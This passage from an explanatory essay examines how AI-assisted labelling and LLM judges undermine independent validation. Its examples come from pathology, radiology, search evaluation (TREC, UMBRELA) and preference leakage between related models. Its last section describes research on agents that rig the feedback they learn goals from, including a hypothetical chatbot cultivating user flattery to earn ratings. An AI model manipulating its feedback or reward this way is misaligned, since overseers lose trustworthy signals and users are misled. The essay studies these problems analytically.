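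Nothing like this happens with temperature. A cold thermometer slightly cools a cup of tea, but physicists can calculate the effect, and it doesn't depend on what anyone calls the tea. Bacteria are a harder case because classifying them does eventually change them. Doctors identify the bacteria and choose drugs accordingly, and the bacteria evolve resistance to those drugs. But they don't respond to knowing what doctors call them, as a person can.

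Looping weakens the kind of evidence that made thermometry convincing, which was agreement between different instruments. Suppose an app tells 100 employees that they are burnt out. Many of them start to notice every sign of tiredness, turn down interesting work and see less of their colleagues. Six months later, a questionnaire and a doctor's interview both find burnout, although neither the questionnaire's designers nor the doctor knew about the app. All three methods may be right about how the employees are now. But their agreement doesn't show that the app was right at the start, because its verdict may have helped cause the burnout. Pouillet didn't have this problem when his instruments agreed about the freezing point of mercury, because the first result couldn't change the temperature at which mercury freezes.

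### What to ask of an instrument

The case for letting an instrument define a concept is stronger if several independent methods support it and are unlikely to share the same errors. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparing a measure with others that nobody has properly validated gives a false sense of security. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools that use arrests as a proxy for crimes, but all of them would miss the same unreported crimes. Pouillet's evidence was better because an air thermometer and a thermocouple are unlikely to go wrong in the same way.

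The definition should also lead to predictions that could turn out false. The Scottish trial tested whether patients would do better if doctors used the lower threshold. They did not, which gave cardiologists a reason to reconsider the threshold. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity included a prediction that toxic comments are likely to make people leave a discussion, but Jigsaw didn't train Perspective API on whether people left.

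Whether a definition is good depends on its purpose, so whoever adopts it should say what it is for. Shah and colleagues found no clear benefit from using the sensitive troponin test to diagnose more people, but they note that it can also identify people at low risk, which shortens hospital stays. Stating the purpose also makes failures easier to see. Some American health systems wanted to give extra help to the patients with the greatest needs, and used software that predicted the cost of their care. According to Jacobs and Wallach, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients one such model selected were Black. Black patients had incurred lower costs than white patients with similar needs, so the software underestimated their needs. If the stated aim had been to find the patients whose care was most expensive, the same result would have looked like success.

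People must be able to revise the definition, and they need evidence to do so. Cardiologists have revised the definition of heart attack four times since 2000, and the American Heart Association's *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction (2026)* (2026) expects regular revisions to continue. Sanfilippo and colleagues could measure how troponin tests had changed the statistics only because Perth's hospitals were still running the older blood tests on nearly all heart attack patients. If an institution stops collecting the old kind of evidence as soon as it adopts a new instrument, it may be unable to tell later whether the change was a mistake.

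These tests are not enough for concepts that include a value judgement. In 1973, the American Psychiatric Association stopped classifying homosexuality as a mental disorder. Evidence contributed, including Evelyn Hooker's 1957 finding that experts couldn't tell gay men from straight men from their psychological test results. But gay activists had also challenged the judgement that homosexuality was a disorder at all, and a more accurate way of identifying gay people would not have answered that challenge.

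Toxicity is a concept of this kind, because calling a comment toxic implies that people shouldn't write it. Jacobs and Wallach argue that when people understand a concept in conflicting ways, disputes about how to measure it are often disputes about values, and institutions should openly treat them that way. A forum could publish the borderline comments that its classifier labels toxic and let its members contest them. It would need to hear from the people who are insulted most often and from those whose harmless comments the classifier keeps flagging.

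## What does agreement with AI-shaped labels show?

Suppose a developer tests a classifier against labels from people who saw its output first, and the labels match that output in 88% of cases. The 88% includes both labels people would have given anyway and labels they copied from the classifier.

Let p be the classifier's agreement with independent labels, and a the chance that a labeller simply adopts its output. Someone who adopts the output always matches it, and someone who doesn't matches it with probability p, so:

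measured agreement = a + (1 − a) × p

Very different values of a and p can produce the same result, as these made-up figures show.

| Chance of adopting the output (a) | Agreement with independent labels (p) | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.88 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The classifier and people working alone disagree on four cases in ten in the top row and about one in eight in the bottom row. Collecting more assisted labels would only make the 0.88 estimate more precise. In statistical terms, p is not identifiable, because several values fit the data equally well however much data there is.

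Collecting some labels without AI assistance would solve this problem. If people working alone match the classifier on 60 of 100 randomly chosen cases, p is about 0.6, give or take ten percentage points, and a is about (0.88 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.7. Schroeder and colleagues could tell that suggestions had inflated GPT-4's score only because a control group had worked without suggestions.

Even p measures agreement, not accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), on using human checkers to audit AI outputs, points out that one human label per output generally can't determine the AI's accuracy if nobody knows how often the checkers are wrong. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) makes a related point about comparing a new test with an imperfect old one. Agreement will be poor whether the new test is much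 better or much worse, and the agency sees no statistical way to tell which. It therefore asks developers in this position to report "percent agreement" instead of sensitivity and specificity.

### Adoption that depends on the case

The formula assumes that people are equally likely to adopt the output on every case. Suppose they adopt it on 70 of 100 cases, but mostly on easy ones: 48 of the 60 where they would have agreed anyway and 22 of the 40 where they wouldn't. Measured agreement is then 82%, not the 88% the formula gives, because adopting the output raises agreement only on cases where people would otherwise have disagreed.

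People may also be more likely to adopt an AI's output when it is right. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, asked seven radiologists to look for fractures in 336 X-ray images of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, which makes bones brittle. They read the images alone and then, at least eight weeks later, with an AI tool. On average, each radiologist changed their answer on 50 images, moving towards the AI's answer on 37 and away from it on 13. The changes towards the AI's answer were right 83% of the time, according to a reference standard from two consultants.

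The radiologists' accuracy per examination rose from 83.4% without the AI to 90.7% with it, although the AI alone scored 74.8%. If they had copied the AI at random, their accuracy would have fallen towards the AI's. They seem to have known when to follow it, though practice may also have helped, since the round with AI always came second. But they were not perfectly selective, since they missed an average of 47 of the 206 individual fractures with the AI and 41 without it.

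### Why assisted people agree with each other

Two people who copy the same source will agree more even if neither has learned anything. Higher agreement between human experts is therefore not enough to show that AI assistance improved their judgment, though developers sometimes present it as a benefit.

Suppose two labellers agree on 70% of cases when they work alone, and each matches the classifier on 60%. Each now adopts the classifier's output 70% of the time, independently of the other. In 49% of cases both adopt it, so they always agree. In 42% only one does, and they agree 60% of the time. In the remaining 9% neither does, and they agree 70% of the time, as before.

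0.49 + 0.42 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 0.7 = 0.805

The two raters' agreement has risen from 70% to 80.5%. If both always adopted the AI's output, they would agree 100% of the time. Agreement was nearly that high among the liver pathologists who accepted AIM-NASH's scores.

Solass, Desteffani and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, found a rise of this kind. Some of the researchers work for Indica Labs, which makes the software they tested. Two pathologists scored breast tumours for HER2, a protein that helps determine which drugs a patient gets. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.46 when they worked by eye and 1.00 when both saw the AI's scores. Three medical students, whose pathology training was a two-hour session, went from 0.44 to 0.78. The students agreed with each other more closely with the AI than the pathologists did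 without it, but this doesn't show that they had become better at pathology than the pathologists.

Solass and colleagues acknowledge that they can't exclude anchoring. They had no independent standard of accuracy, only the original clinical reports, which differed from the AI on 7 of 49 HER2 cases. A genetic test called FISH could have checked borderline tumours, but they didn't use it systematically.

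When researchers have independent labels, they can check whether greater agreement comes with greater accuracy. Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, gave eight pathologists 115 slides of throat biopsies that two other experts had already labelled. With AI assistance, the average kappa between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74, and their accuracy in identifying invasive cancer rose from 90.2% to 92.7%. However, in 19 readings both the AI and the assisted pathologist missed a cancer, and in five of these the pathologist had found it when working alone. Accuracy improved overall, but the rise in agreement did not reveal these five errors.

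### Can statistics recover the accuracy?

Statisticians have ways to estimate accuracy when no test is fully trustworthy. A latent class model treats each patient's true condition as unknown and infers it from how several tests agree and disagree. The simplest version assumes that the tests make their mistakes independently. If two tests are right with probability x and y, for ill and healthy patients alike, they agree with probability:

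xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)

Three tests make three pairs, so we can work out all three accuracies. The table shows this for the two labellers and the classifier from the example above.

| | Labellers work alone | Labellers see the output |
|---|---|---|
| Each labeller agrees with the classifier | 60% | 88% |
| The labellers agree with each other | 70% | 80.5% |
| Estimated accuracy of each labeller | 82% | 89% |
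| Estimated accuracy of the classifier | 66% | 99% |

The classifier hasn't changed, but its estimated accuracy has jumped from 66% to 99%. The model treats the labellers' agreement with the classifier as evidence that all three are right, because it assumes they have no other reason to agree. The three agreement figures would not reveal this mistake.

This assumption often fails even without AI assistance, for example when two tests measure the same substance in the blood. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* warns that ignoring such connections can bias the estimates. More complex models allow for shared errors, but they can have too many unknowns to estimate. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* discusses a case in which one test is used twice alongside an imperfect reference test. The eight possible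 combinations of results provide seven independent frequencies, but a full model has 13 unknowns: one for how common the disease is, six for the accuracy of the tests and six for their shared errors. The review makes the problem solvable by assuming, among other things, that the reference test's errors are unrelated to those of the test under study, but this assumption is in doubt when the reference labels are made with AI assistance.

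The FDA adds that different models can fit the same data equally well and still give very different estimates of accuracy. It recommends reporting results from several models.

### When both cut-offs move

So far, the classifier has stayed the same while people copied it. If the developer also retrains it on those people's labels, both can shift towards each other's labels.

Suppose doctors and a classifier both judge scans by the size of a shadow, on a scale from 0 to 100. At first, the doctors diagnose disease above 50 and the classifier above 40. In each round, retraining moves the classifier's cut-off 30% of the way towards the doctors', and working with the classifier moves the doctors' cut-off 10% of the way towards the classifier's. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, then 3.6, and eventually vanishes, with both cut-offs at 47.5.

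The developer has also kept the labels the doctors gave a set of scans before the first round. The table compares these labels with later ones for the same scans, assuming the shadows' sizes are spread evenly across the scale.

| Round | Doctors' cut-off | Classifier's cut-off | Doctors and classifier agree | Classifier matches frozen labels | Doctors match frozen labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
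| Start | 50 | 40 | 90% | 90% | 100% |
| 1 | 49 | 43 | 94% | 93% | 99% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 44.8 | 96.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% |
| Eventually | 47.5 | 47.5 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The doctors have moved a quarter of the way to the classifier's original standard, so 25 of every 1,000 patients now get a diagnosis that the same doctors would not have given them at the start. A developer who used only current labels would see only that agreement had risen to 100%, and might conclude that the classifier had learned the doctors' standard perfectly.

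Locking the classifier would make the doctors' cut-off move further. The classifier's cut-off would stay at 40, and the doctors' would approach it, reaching about 41 after 20 rounds.

### What frozen labels can't show

Frozen labels show that the doctors' standard has moved, but not whether it should have. The 25 extra patients may be healthy, or they may have an early form of the disease that doctors used to miss. Or a new treatment may have made it worth diagnosing people with smaller shadows. Frozen cases also can't include anything that didn't exist when the developer collected them, such as the lung changes that COVID-19 causes.

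A frozen label is independent of a later classifier, but it isn't necessarily accurate. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review about detecting inflammation around tooth roots, treats independence and accuracy as separate properties. An expert who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent standard for the X-ray. But such scans miss about one in ten of the cases that tissue samples confirm.

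Standards can also shift without AI, as the grading of prostate cancer did. Pathologists give these cancers a Gleason score based on how abnormal the tissue's growth patterns look. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* describes a study of biopsies that pathologists first graded in 1990–1992 and a specialist regraded in 2002–2004. Of the 454 biopsies originally scored 6, 171 got a higher score the second time. The tissue was the same, though the specialist's expertise may explain part of the change.

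Researchers can check whether a change like this is an improvement by looking at what happened to the patients, but comparing survival within each category can mislead them. Suppose 10 of 100 patients with low scores die, as do 40 of 100 with high scores. If pathologists rescore 20 of the low-score patients as high, including five of those who die, the death rate falls from 10% to about 6% in the low group and from 40% to about 38% in the high group, but the same 50 people die. *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* describes this effect, in which relabelling patients seems to improve outcomes although no patient does better.

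A better test is to follow the patients whose labels changed. *Clinical Validation of the 2005 ISUP Gleason Grading System* reports on 333 men whose prostate tissue pathologists had regraded under newer rules. Within five years of surgery, the cancer had spread in 8.4% of the men whose score stayed the same, 24.5% of those whose score rose by one point, 44.4% of those whose score rose by two and none of those whose score fell. The men started with different scores, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is good evidence that the new rules moved scores in the right direction.

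### "People were unreliable anyway"

Someone could accept all this and still welcome the convergence. If experts often contradict each other, their original labels were never a good standard, and moving towards a consistent classifier could be progress.

Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*, provide some of the best evidence for this view. They note that pathologists disagree about Gleason grades in 30% to 50% of cases. They trained an AI on pathologists' annotations and tested it on 1,517 men whose prostates had been removed, 53 of whom later died of prostate cancer. The AI's C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the one who dies sooner had the higher risk score, was 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the grades in the original pathology reports. Pathologists had put 436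 men in the three highest grade groups. The AI put 181 of these men in its two lowest risk groups, and none of the 181 died of prostate cancer during the study.

The comparison somewhat favours the AI, because the researchers used deaths among the other patients to convert its findings into each man's risk score but did not tune the pathologists' grades this way. However, they report similar results with a simpler conversion that followed the pathologists' own rules. An AI that learns from inconsistent experts can evidently outperform them, probably in part because many of their mistakes cancel out.

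That supports the classifier, but convergence also makes people's mistakes more alike, so a majority vote corrects fewer of them. Suppose five doctors each misdiagnose 20% of patients, and their mistakes are unrelated. A majority vote of the five is wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five adopt the answers of a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, each doctor makes half as many mistakes, but the majority vote is now wrong 10% of the time.

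Sühr, Samadi and Farronato (2024), in *A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration*, show when convergence improves performance. They model a firm that repeatedly retrains a classifier on the decisions of the people the classifier assists. Each new classifier is worse than the last if people make the output they see worse, and better if they improve it, until they can't improve it further. Either way, the process can end at a stable point where the people and the classifier perform equally well, so a firm that can only compare them with each other can't tell whether performance has improved or worsened.

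Sühr and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 1,408 people had to pack the most valuable set of items into a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. A computer can find the best answer, so the researchers could score every solution against it. People who saw AI suggestions worth 72% of the maximum value achieved 89%, and people who saw suggestions worth 92% achieved about 93%. The researchers estimate that if models were repeatedly retrained on people's answers, performance would settle at around 92%, slightly above the 91% that people achieved without AI. However, they trained the models in the experiment on the best solutions and didn't run the retraining loop.

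This result is encouraging, but the screen showed the value of both the person's solution and the AI's, which made the better answer unusually easy to recognise. A doctor looking at a borderline scan has no such display. Even with both values shown, people sometimes submitted a solution worse than the one the AI had offered.

A hospital could test whether convergence has improved diagnoses by asking an expert to review only the cases where doctors and the classifier originally disagreed. The FDA advises against using such reviews to calculate accuracy. Suppose the doctors and the classifier agree on 90 of 100 scans, and the expert sides with the classifier on six of the other ten. The classifier's accuracy is 96% if it is right about all 90 scans the expert didn't review. If it is wrong about nine of those, its accuracy is 87%. When the expert's verdicts are trustworthy, the review can show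 whether the doctors or the classifier are right more often, but not how accurate either is.

Without a trusted standard, the measured value of AI assistance can depend on whose labels the researchers choose. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI. The AI had learned from the labels of the public collection that supplied the X-rays. It raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%, measured against that collection's labels. A panel of one radiologist and two trainees then graded the X-rays without seeing those labels or the AI's answers, and considered 23 of the 50 too borderline to call. On the other 27, the students' accuracy measured against the panel's grades rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, an increase that was not statistically significant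 in the main analysis.

Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 borderline X-rays. On these, seeing the AI's output moved 116 answers towards the collection's label and 26 away from it. The students may have been learning to see early arthritis, or just picking up the collection's labelling conventions. The panel can't settle this, because its members agreed little before discussing their grades (kappa 0.18). Following the patients might settle it, since some will develop worse pain or need a new knee.

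Toxicity labels can't be checked against a later outcome, the way a diagnosis of knee arthritis can be checked against whether the patient goes on to need a knee replacement. Suppose moderators used to disagree about sarcastic jokes, and after a year with a classifier they all remove the ones it flags. Their decisions are more consistent, which helps users who want to know what they may post. But this consistency doesn't show that the decisions are correct, because moderators would be just as consistent if they followed an arbitrary rule, such as removing every comment that contains the letter Q.

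Evidence that the moderators' judgement had improved would have to come from other people. Readers who had never seen the classifier's scores, including members of the groups the jokes are about, could compare the old and new decisions without knowing which were which. If most preferred the new decisions and could explain why, that would be evidence of improvement. If members of those groups preferred the new decisions and everyone else preferred the old ones, the moderators' earlier disagreement probably had a cause besides unreliability. They may have disagreed about whose interests should count for more, and the classifier would have settled that question without discussion.

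## Does the same circle arise when AI helps to judge AI?

Language models now grade other language models' work. A chatbot's answer to an open question rarely has an answer key, and people are slow to read thousands of answers. So developers give the question and answer to a second model, called the judge, with instructions to score the answer or to pick the better of two. Such a judge is a classifier, like the clinic's scan reader, and developers check it against people in the same way. But the judge may be closely related to the models it grades, and the people who check its grades often see those grades before judging the answers themselves.

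Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued about this most openly. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the American standards institute NIST has run since 1991, gives competing teams the same queries, and each team's system returns a ranked list of documents or passages. Assessors grade the highest-ranked results, and these grades become the answer key for scoring every system. Soboroff reports in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) that the grading for one typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks.

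### The case for AI judges

Microsoft's search engine, Bing, has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and Thakur, 2024) reproduced Bing's method as a free tool that uses GPT-4o. The tool grades each passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and answering it at least partly).

Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, tested UMBRELA on 77 entries to a TREC competition. NIST's assessors graded passages for 27 queries without help, while UMBRELA covered all 301. The researchers then ranked the entries twice on the 27 shared queries, once with each set of grades, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

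tau = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Tau was 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed about only five or six pairs in every 100. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that the tool can replace human assessors for ranking systems in competitions like this one. They also thought the tool was right in some of its disagreements with assessors. For example, an assessor gave top marks to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage when the query was about cancer rates on the east coast.

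UMBRELA was more lenient than the assessors. Of the 332 passages for an average query, the assessors graded 172 as irrelevant and UMBRELA graded 108. Leniency needn't distort the ranking of systems if it helps them all about equally. No second person graded the same queries, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed with each other any better than the assessors agreed with UMBRELA.

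The study also gives some evidence about what happens when assessors see the AI's grades. For two other sets of about 30 queries, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded irrelevant. The assessors then graded the rest, either without seeing UMBRELA's grades or with the passages grouped by those grades. The table shows how closely the system rankings based on the assessors' grades matched those based on UMBRELA's.

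| How the assessors worked | Tau for single queries, on average | Tau for the overall ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Without help | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| On the remaining passages, without seeing grades | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| On the remaining passages, seeing grades | 0.718 | 0.867 |

Seeing the grades seems to have made the assessors agree with them more on individual queries, although each row covers different queries, so chance could explain some of the rise. It didn't make the overall rankings more similar, probably because disagreements about single queries mostly cancel out in an average. Assisted labels may therefore work nearly as well for ranking systems, but they could be much worse for checking whether the AI grades individual passages correctly.

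### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff, a co-author of that study, argues the opposite in his own paper. He says that a model that writes the answer key sets a ceiling on the performance anyone can measure. Suppose ten passages answer a query. The judge recognises eight of them and wrongly accepts two others, so its key also contains ten. A search system that returns exactly the ten right passages scores 80%, while one that copies the judge scores 100%, even though two of its passages are useless. A later, better model will therefore look worse than the judge when scored against the judge's key.

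Soboroff accepts that an answer key written by people also limits the performance a test can measure. A system that is better than the assessors loses a point wherever it corrects one of their mistakes. He finds this tolerable because search engines exist to do what people would do themselves with unlimited time, so human judgment is the ideal. There is no such reason to treat a language model's judgment as the ideal, and the systems being compared probably already contain the model.

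The argument applies only to answer keys made of judgements, not to mathematics problems with known answers or to the prostate cancer study in which patients' deaths showed that an AI had outperformed the pathologists' original grades. It is also less worrying for systems well below the ceiling, since a flawed key can still show that a poor system is worse than a mediocre one.

Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that has information the competitors lack, such as human grades for the same queries. An earlier paper, *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), suggests another, since a judge might be too expensive to run as a search engine. But it adds that this protection fails if developers use the judge only to re-order a few documents.

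### When the systems contain the judge

*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) examines a system that Clarke's team designed to exploit automatic grading and entered in the same competition. The system collected passages from 15 preliminary searches and ranked them mainly by language models' judgements. It came fifth when UMBRELA graded the results and 28th when people did.

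They then simulated a competition in which every team used UMBRELA. They re-ordered each entry's passages by UMBRELA's grades and scored the results against both answer keys. This consistently improved the entries' scores on the human key, so developers have a good reason to do it. But the two keys now produced less similar rankings of the systems.

| Systems compared | Tau for the original entries | Tau after re-ordering by UMBRELA |
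|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five re-ordered systems, tau was −0.40, meaning the keys ordered seven of the ten pairs differently. Five systems is a tiny sample, and the human grades covered only 27 queries. Agreement among the top 20 was also poor before the re-ordering, so circularity explains only part of the problem there. Its effect on the scores is clearer, since twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

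Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, catalogue the ways in which such evaluations fail. They announce 13, but their list has 14.

| Where the problem arises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The evaluation | The judge's grades influence the system's design; the system contains the judge; judges prefer text from their own model; all judges think alike |
| The test of the judge | Overall rankings match but individual labels don't; the test includes only old systems; the model behind the judge changes |
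| The search system | Its model has already seen the test; models learn from other models' output; developers tune it to one score; outsiders manipulate it |
| The human checkers | They approve the AI's labels without much thought; nobody can tell what a label was based on; a model can guess answers that were supposed to be secret |

The paper accepts AI judges under conditions that include recent validation against real users' judgements and evidence that the judge hasn't influenced the systems under test. Two companies in the paper show how this can work. Valence, which makes an AI workplace coach, found that its judge rated the coaching higher than people did. It now uses separate models for coaching and scoring, and calibrates the scores against human labels. Canva, a design company, has a model invent a document and a query that someone might use to find it again, so the right answer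 is fixed before any search system runs. Canva then tests promising changes on real users.

Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that an AI judge's success makes its scores less reliable. Researchers first show that the judge agrees with people when rating systems that don't contain it. Developers then build the judge into their systems because it improves them. These new systems no longer resemble the ones used to validate the judge, and their scores partly measure their access to it. Eventually, companies may adopt worse systems because they score higher. Varying the judge's instructions or combining several judges doesn't solve this, since developers can build those into their systems too.

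Experiments support the early steps of this argument, and the simulation supports the claim that scores then become misleading. The claim that companies will deploy worse systems as a result is still a prediction. Dietz says that using similar judges on both sides is now common, and *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG* (2026), which describes an entry to the latest competition, lists "ensemble judging" among its methods. As a remedy, Dietz proposes collecting fresh human judgements on current systems in every round.

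### Judges that favour their relatives

An AI judge can be biased towards a system it isn't part of. Developers often train a new model, the student, on answers written by an existing one, the teacher. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours students whose teacher is related to the judge.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of the same small model on each set of answers. The resulting students competed in pairs on two standard benchmarks, with their teachers as judges. For each student, the researchers calculated how much its own teacher favoured it:

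excess = (win rate with its own teacher judging − average win rate) / average win rate

A student's excess is the percentage by which its win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across the two teachers. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two students' excesses. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. Its average is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so its excess is 20%. If Gemini's student has the same excess, the score is 20%.

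The table gives scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini, or of models derived from them.

| Relation between the judge and the teacher | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The teacher had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different models from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, but an earlier series | 2.8% |

The bias score was close to zero when GPT-4o and Llama judged each other's students. It also fell sharply, to 5.2%, when the teachers only chose between pairs of answers instead of writing the answers the student learned from. Bias was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on more subjective ones, such as writing.

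These scores show that each judge favours its own student, but not which judge is wrong. Li and colleagues therefore also used comparisons that people had already decided, in which one of the answers came from a model trained on GPT-4's output. GPT-4 wrongly preferred that model more often than it wrongly preferred the other one, and the two error rates differed by 17.8 percentage points. Correcting GPT-4's scores with a separate set of examples reduced the gap to 7.3 points.

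Asking a judge not to score related models probably wouldn't work, because judges may not recognise them. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify their students' writing, the judges did about as well as chance. The texts did differ recognisably, since a small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time. Rewriting answers to remove their style roughly halved the score for GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the judges seem to have been rewarding a familiar style, at least in part. These models are several generations old, and the bias in current judges could be quite different in size.

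### Standards that change during grading

People's standards also change when they grade AI output, sometimes for good reasons. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals use EvalGen, a tool for building automatic judges. The professionals reviewed a model's attempts to pick out well-known people and organisations in tweets, marked them good or bad, and chose criteria for the judge.

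Participants needed criteria to grade, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria or reinterpreted existing ones, then changed earlier grades. One said that grading had revealed rules that weren't in the original instructions. Another, who had chosen criteria first, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before starting.

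This movement can be learning. Suppose a reviewer of medical chatbots approves a short, clear answer about a painkiller. Ten answers later, a similar answer includes a warning about the maximum dose, and the reviewer realises that the first should have had one too. The revised grade is better, and a developer who insisted on the original would be keeping a mistake.

EvalGen could also have influenced its users. GPT-4 suggested criteria, and eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised that the suggestions reflected what they wanted. Perhaps the suggestions put into words what they already thought. But six of them had asked for suggestions before writing any criteria or grading anything in the tool, so nobody knows what they would have written alone. Shankar and colleagues were studying how people use such a tool, and a study of nine people without a comparison group can't show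 whether the suggestions changed what participants wanted or only expressed it.

### Three divisions of labour

Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares three ways to divide the work between people and AI.

| Division of labour | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The AI gives a verdict and people review it | Fast, and people can catch obvious mistakes | People see the verdict before forming their own opinion |
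| People label without seeing the AI's verdict | The labels are independent | The work is tiring, and people grade inconsistently or overlook details |
| People write the criteria and the AI applies them | People decide what matters, and the AI handles the volume | The AI may misapply the criteria, or influence how people word them |

Dietz favours the third and has built a prototype. In one example, an expert reads reports about the avocado trade, highlights a passage about criminal gangs in Mexico and notes that the popularity of avocados has increased crime. The AI turns the note into a question about how demand for avocados has contributed to crime, then searches every system's report for an answer. The expert decides whether a report must answer that question, should answer it, or should avoid the subject. Anyone can look up which questions a low-scoring report failed to answer.

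The AI can't add criteria of its own, and the expert writes the note before the AI suggests any wording, which is an advantage over reviewing finished verdicts. But the prototype also shows which reports the AI thinks a question matches, so that the expert can reword it. An expert might then settle for a question the AI handles well instead of the one that matters, as could happen when moderators rewrite a policy until GPT-4 applies it correctly. The paper doesn't test whether the tool leads to better evaluations. Someone would still have to check the AI's matches by judging a sample of the reports before seeing the AI's answers.

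People could also combine the divisions by writing criteria after reading some outputs, letting the AI apply those criteria, and labeling a random sample without seeing the AI's grades. That would leave room for criteria drift and show whether the AI's grades match independent ones.

### Systems that can influence their own goals

In the cases so far, developers or student models could benefit from a bias the judge already had. A system that learns its goal from feedback might also gain by changing the feedback. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this possibility theoretically. It considers an agent, a program that chooses actions, which learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. The reward function defines the agent's goal by scoring each course of events.

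Their example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Being a banker is worth 10 points to someone whose goal is banking, and being a doctor is worth 1 point to someone whose goal is medicine. The child can ask either parent and will stick to the first answer.

| What the child knows beforehand | What choosing a parent does | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but not on which career | Reveals the answer they share | Uninfluenceable |
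| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Chooses the goal | Riggable |

A process is riggable if the agent can shift, on average, which reward function it ends up with. It is unriggable if, at every stage, this average is the same for every policy π (a rule for choosing actions):

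Σ P(h | π) × R(h) is the same for every π

Here h is a complete record of what the agent did and observed, P(h | π) is the probability of that record under the policy, and R(h) is the reward function the agent has learned by the end, averaged over the possibilities if the agent is still uncertain. The sum covers all possible records.

A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the goal and the agent's actions can only provide evidence about those facts. This is a stronger condition than being unriggable. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a program plays white or black at chess, and the program is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can reverse its goal so that it is rewarded for losing. There is still a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the program earns the most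 reward by reversing its goal.

Armstrong and colleagues also tested a simple learning program on a grid of 12 squares containing two parents, some money and a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would say "doctor", and the program could predict this. But its rules gave equal weight to both careers until it asked. The program learned never to ask, because taking the money without asking was worth about 5 points by its own count, compared with less than 1 for asking and becoming a doctor.

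A chatbot that keeps learning from its users' ratings could face a similar incentive. If its replies gradually lead users to expect flattery, their later ratings will reward flattery, even if they rate every reply honestly. The grid experiment doesn't show how often trained language models do anything like this. Li and colleagues tested trained language models, but the student models benefited from a bias the judges already had. In Clarke and Dietz's competition entry, people rather than a model exploited the judge.

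Armstrong and colleagues propose defining the goal by what the feedback would have been without the agent's influence. An agent told to pursue whatever goal is in an envelope an hour from now can write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if the instruction instead refers to what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on. An independent label uses the same idea, since it is meant to be the judgement a person would have made without the classifier.

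An uninfluenceable goal requires people to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. But Shankar and colleagues found that people can't fully specify their criteria before they have seen the outputs. A developer who fixes the criteria at the start prevents the AI from influencing them, but also prevents people from correcting them when an output reveals something they overlooked.

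## How can evaluators keep an independent check?

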